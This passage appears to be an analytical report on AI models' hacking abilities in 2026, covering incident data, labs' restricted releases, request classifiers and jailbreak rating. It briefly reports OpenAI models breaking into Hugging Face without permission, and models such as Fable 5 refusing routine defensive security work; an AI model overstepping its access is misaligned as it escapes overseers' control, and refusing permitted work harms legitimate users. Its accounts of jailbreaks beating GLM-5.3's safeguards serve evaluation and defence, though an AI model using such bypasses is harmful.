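That share probably understates the real harm. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) describes its figures as a conservative lower bound on economic losses, because they include only what policyholders could claim, and 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open. The data also begin in 2019, two years after NotPetya, and leaving out a single event of that size can change conclusions about rare disasters.

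The highest estimate of NotPetya's cost, $10 billion, is 2% of the yearly cost of cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues assume, so a 2% increase in ordinary cybercrime would do as much financial damage as one more NotPetya every year. If the true yearly cost is $100 billion, the bottom of their range, the increase would have to be 10%. Either way, a model that made common attacks moderately more productive could cause as much financial harm as one that made a rare disaster possible.

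Attacks can also cause harm beyond financial losses. NotPetya disrupted a hospital network, and a future worm could do far more damage than NotPetya did. Many safety frameworks and laws are also meant to prevent single catastrophes. Under the definition OpenAI adopted for California's law, one attack that causes $1 billion in losses counts as catastrophic, but 10,000 separate attacks with the same total losses do not. A developer that wants to reduce the total harm from hacking has good reason to focus on operations, while one that mainly wants to prevent the largest single events has more reason to worry about exploits. The incident data can't settle which aim a developer should have.

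The evidence from large campaigns does not clearly favour one of the two readings either. In 2025, a group using the name of the CL0P extortion gang exploited the Oracle zero-day to steal documents from many organisations. Mandiant found the malware from that campaign in 3.2% of its investigations, more than any other malware. But in the first half of the year, another group stole data on a large scale without a new exploit, by persuading employees over the phone to give it access to their companies' online software.

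### What cheap exploits would change

The strongest evidence that exploit development still limits attackers comes from the flaws they stop using. Verizon followed about 1,000 flaws over six years and estimated how likely attackers were to return to each one. The chance of a new attack within the next 30 days falls by roughly half once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, by half again at 90 days, and by half again at around nine months, to about an eighth of its starting level.

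Verizon's explanation is that attackers have to develop exploits and keep searching for vulnerable systems, and can only do so for a limited number of flaws at once. Verizon adds that AI could overturn this assumption. If the explanation is right, attackers currently neglect many flaws they could exploit because the work isn't worth it. A model that made the work much easier would lead attackers to exploit these flaws. Past data on how attackers get in would not show this effect, because they cover only the exploits that somebody thought worth building.

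Cheaper exploits might therefore do most of their damage on ordinary, unpatched systems. Organisations leave at least 60% of cases unrepaired after a week, so if attackers could exploit most newly announced flaws as cheaply as Mythos Preview built its $2,000 Linux exploit, they would find most systems still open. They would not need a zero-day or a way past a hardened target's defences. A threshold based only on exploits against fully patched systems would not cover this danger.

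This argument has limits. A new exploit for a flaw adds little if working code is already circulating, as it probably is for many of the flaws that attackers use every day. Attackers also need time and people to turn access into money. If they already have more access than they can use, cheaper exploits may mainly lower the price of access, with little effect on the number of victims. But this second limit is weaker if AI also runs the operation, as it largely did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

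Verizon's next report should give a first indication of whether exploits or operations limit attackers more. If it keeps to its usual calendar, it will cover November 2025 to October 2026, including almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If a shortage of exploits was limiting attackers and AI has started to ease it, more groups should be attacking each flaw and starting sooner after the fix is released. If operations are the tighter limit, the share of intrusions that begin with an exploit could rise while the number of victims and their losses stay much the same.

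## Release decisions made under cyber thresholds

AI companies have had to make release decisions without good data on what limits attackers. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each limited access to at least one model because of its hacking ability. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed a model for the same reason and then let anyone download it.

| 2026 | Model | Stage of the deciding evidence | Restriction |
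|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's first model treated as High | Unclear, probably discovery and exploit development | General release with added safeguards |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit development | Vetted defenders only |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Exploit development | General release, with many cyber requests blocked |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Discovery and exploit development | Two-week delay, then open to all |
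| August–September | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened-target exploitation | Strongest cyber functions for selected testers |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | No single stage | Vetted defenders first |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Discovery and exploit development | Selected security customers only |

### The first High rating

In February, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It applies a level whenever it can't rule that level out. The public evidence closest in time was the jump in its models' capture-the-flag scores the previous autumn, which reflects skill at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits in small programs.

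OpenAI released the model to the public despite the rating. At this level, it relies on training models to refuse harmful requests, automated screening, and later detection of misuse, and it says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch.

OpenAI gave its High rating to models it released in very different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol was a general-purpose model, while GPT-5.6-Cyber was available only to vetted defenders. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, reports that the Cyber model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than standard Sol. Because the two models had the same capability rating, the difference in access probably had more to do with how rarely the Cyber model refuses than with how capable it is.

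### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release on 7 April, although its main safety policy had no cyber threshold. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. According to the paper, Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability before long and wanted defenders to have a head start.

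Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic based its release decision on exploit development, but most of the reported benefit came from vulnerability discovery.

Some people doubted that the restriction achieved much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. That would be a strong objection to a restriction based on discovery, but it is weaker here because the clearest evidence of Mythos Preview's lead concerned exploits. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected the main danger to come from a shorter time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and predicted more attacks on known, unpatched flaws over the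 following months.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Within about two months, Anthropic had gone from restricting a whole model to restricting some requests to a similar one. Through Glasswing, vetted users could still get capabilities that the public models might block.

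### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

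On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. The most important evidence, ahead of any test of a whole attack, was the exploit chains that Astra had built against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The UK's AI Security Institute published its results for Astra on a hardened network only in December.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It planned to give the public a version with safeguards, and to give the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to defenders in Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals.

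The two announcements were 25 days apart, so OpenAI's highest cyber level led to a short delay and tighter access. That may have been reasonable if the safeguards are as good as OpenAI thinks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, though OpenAI also has screening systems to catch such requests.

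The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It took these steps because of what a model had done without permission.

### Argon and GPT-6 Cyber

Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached its cyber uplift level 1. That level covers the whole attack, so the finding doesn't identify which skill raised the concern. Argon's perfect score on Google's hard hacking challenges probably contributed to the finding.

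Google gave trusted defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program. They got the model without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google reported that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google also limited its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to vetted defenders at first (Kovacs, 29 October 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

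A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) lists OpenAI's results on the Linux kernel, where the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 (55%) of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research tools.

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the 948 exploited flaws were previously unknown. The exploits, like Mythos Preview's Linux exploits, work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Researchers also used the model to find 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox.

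OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, as expected for a model based on Astra. It first admitted a few customers from Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced work such as simulated attacks, and planned to admit the rest within weeks. A restricted release can therefore widen considerably without a change in the model's rating. How well the restriction works depends on how carefully OpenAI vets its customers and whether they keep their accounts secure.

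### GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model privately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners would have access.

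*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, thought Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But a person who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring, because only the training is part of the model itself.

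Z.ai's own results differ sharply by stage. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives these figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym* (triggering known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| *ExploitBench* (exploit development) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| *ExploitGym*, six-hour limit (exploit development) | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws but well behind at exploiting them.

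CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model (quoted by Fasano and colleagues). Anthropic published an assessment on 29 September comparing GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on *ExploitBench*, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. On a second test, which required taking control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's previous model succeeded on none.

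An Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several new flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. It also chose the tests and knows its own safeguards better than anyone else does. But other sources support its view of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. CAISI and Z.ai had both described the model as unusually capable, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular saw it complete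 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is also some evidence that exploit skill alone doesn't quickly lead to damage. But a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

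### How much time a threshold buys

A limit on one company's model can only delay attackers until they can get a similar model elsewhere. Several groups have estimated how long that takes for open-weight models:

- AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of about four months.
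- For Epoch AI, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic's exploit tests suggest a shorter gap for GLM-5.3 than Epoch's six to seven months, if Epoch's estimate is also counted back from the model's release. The GLM-5.3 weights came out around the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. The estimates may differ because Epoch combines many kinds of cyber test, whereas Anthropic's two benchmarks both measure exploit development.

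The GLM-5.3 weights came out roughly 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which is not long for repairing software. Anthropic allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing the details, and Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to finish repairing flaws that attackers were known to exploit. A flaw that took the full 135 days and then another 43 would stay open for 178 days, longer than the gap between the two events. Many makers work much faster than the deadline, but the calculation also leaves out the time needed to find the flaw.

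Defenders benefit from this period only if they have the model. Delaying a model for everyone gives a company time to improve its safeguards, but nobody outside the company can use the model to repair anything. Project Glasswing and Fairwind are better in this respect.

The head start also helps defenders more at some stages than at others. If defenders find and fix a flaw before attackers do, exploits that depend on it won't work on updated machines. There is no similar fix for a model that is good at running intrusions with stolen passwords. Defenders would need better login systems and closer monitoring, which an organisation may take years to introduce. So a threshold on operational deployment might address more of the harm but let defenders do less with the head start.

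In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe doubts that one stage matters so much. He argues that most of the criminal economy "isn't bottlenecked by any one task" and could change greatly once attackers can privately run agents that help with many tasks. On this view, a moderately skilled open model is more dangerous than a model that is brilliant at writing exploits but stays under a company's control. GLM-5.2 reached the level of Opus 4.6, which never completed AISI's simulated company network, so attackers using it would still have to do part of the work themselves. Saxe has this arrangement in mind, with one person supervising a team of agents.

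Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and private systems. The short lag supports this view over the long term. But securing systems takes time, so a limit that lasts several months can be useful even if it is certain to fail eventually.

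### Sorting requests instead of models

A company can also release one model to everyone and decide request by request what the model will help with, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes four classes of cyber use that automated classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Class | Examples | Main stages covered | Usual response |
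|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, data theft, sabotage | Operational deployment | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, moving through a network | Exploit development and operational deployment | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Reconnaissance and some vulnerability discovery | Mostly allow |
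| Benign | Secure coding, repairing flaws, responding to incidents | Defence | Allow |

The classes amount to a choice of attack stage. Anthropic lets the public use Fable 5 for most reconnaissance and some discovery, but blocks its use for exploit development and later stages. A company can separate stages much more finely by blocking requests than by withholding whole models, because a model that is excellent at exploit development is usually good at discovery too.

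The difficult cases are in discovery. The low-risk class covers flaws that other models or tools could find, but neither the user nor the classifier can determine in advance whether a search will turn up something new. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging component. A model that identified it before its disclosure in December 2021 would have given an attacker a major advantage, but identifying it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners can already detect it.

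A draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) adds up four scores: how much the attacker gains over public tools, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Because the first score is relative to public tools, the same output can receive a high rating one year and a very low one the next as those tools improve.

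That reasoning applies less well to exploit development. When a software maker announces a flaw, help with finding it becomes worthless to an attacker, but help with exploiting it can become more valuable the same day. Working exploit code may be worth a great deal until others publish their own, because so many users install fixes late. A fixed list of dangerous requests would not reflect this change, though a company can at least update its classifiers without retraining or withdrawing the model.

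Request-level limits also work only when the company runs the model itself, so they don't restrict GLM-5.3 on a private computer. OpenAI argues more generally that because attackers and defenders rely on the same knowledge and techniques, neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough on its own.

### The cost to defenders

Both kinds of restriction hinder legitimate security work. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the actions it blocks in Fable 5 are routine for professional testers, and says it is blocking them until it has better ways to give only trusted users access. It also gave the model a wider safety margin than its predecessors, so Fable 5 may refuse harmless requests that the classifiers can't clearly identify as safe.

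Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models were refusing many cyber defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company wanted, and might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

Daybreak is meant to reduce this burden. Its Blue tier covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and its Red tier covers more advanced work, including checking that an exploit works. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. The credits help, but applicants still have to pass the vetting, which is probably harder for a volunteer maintainer than for a large bank.

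Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. A tester whom the American companies refuse or never get round to approving can download it, but so can an attacker. This makes the companies' restrictions harder to justify as open models improve. The restrictions are easier to justify for the newest models, which are still far ahead of open models in exploit development.

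### Secrecy about weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of their unreleased models had independently led both companies to weak points in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses come from the mathematics itself and are as old as the methods, and the companies' usual approach to software flaws does not fit them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

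They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did not report a working attack and saw no immediate threat to the public, so discovering vulnerabilities was apparently enough to justify this much secrecy. But discovery alone does not meet the company thresholds that mention new vulnerabilities.

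There is good reason to treat this kind of discovery differently from an ordinary software flaw, which the software's maker can often repair with a small update. When a mathematical assumption behind an algorithm is mistaken, users have to replace the algorithm everywhere it occurs. The companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Even after users switch, an attacker who has stored their old encrypted messages might be able to read them years later.

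Outsiders can't judge how serious the discovery is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that two US government notices of 2 December gave different impressions. In one, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the agency alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be right if the weaknesses are hard to exploit now but endanger secrets that governments need to keep for a long time.

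Keeping the discoveries secret also works only for a limited time. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. That period ends almost seven months after the statement, which is about as long as Epoch's estimate of the open-model lag. Nobody has measured that lag for this kind of mathematics, and it would start from the discoveries, which came before the statement. Organisations with fewer engineers than Anthropic and OpenAI will probably take longer to switch.
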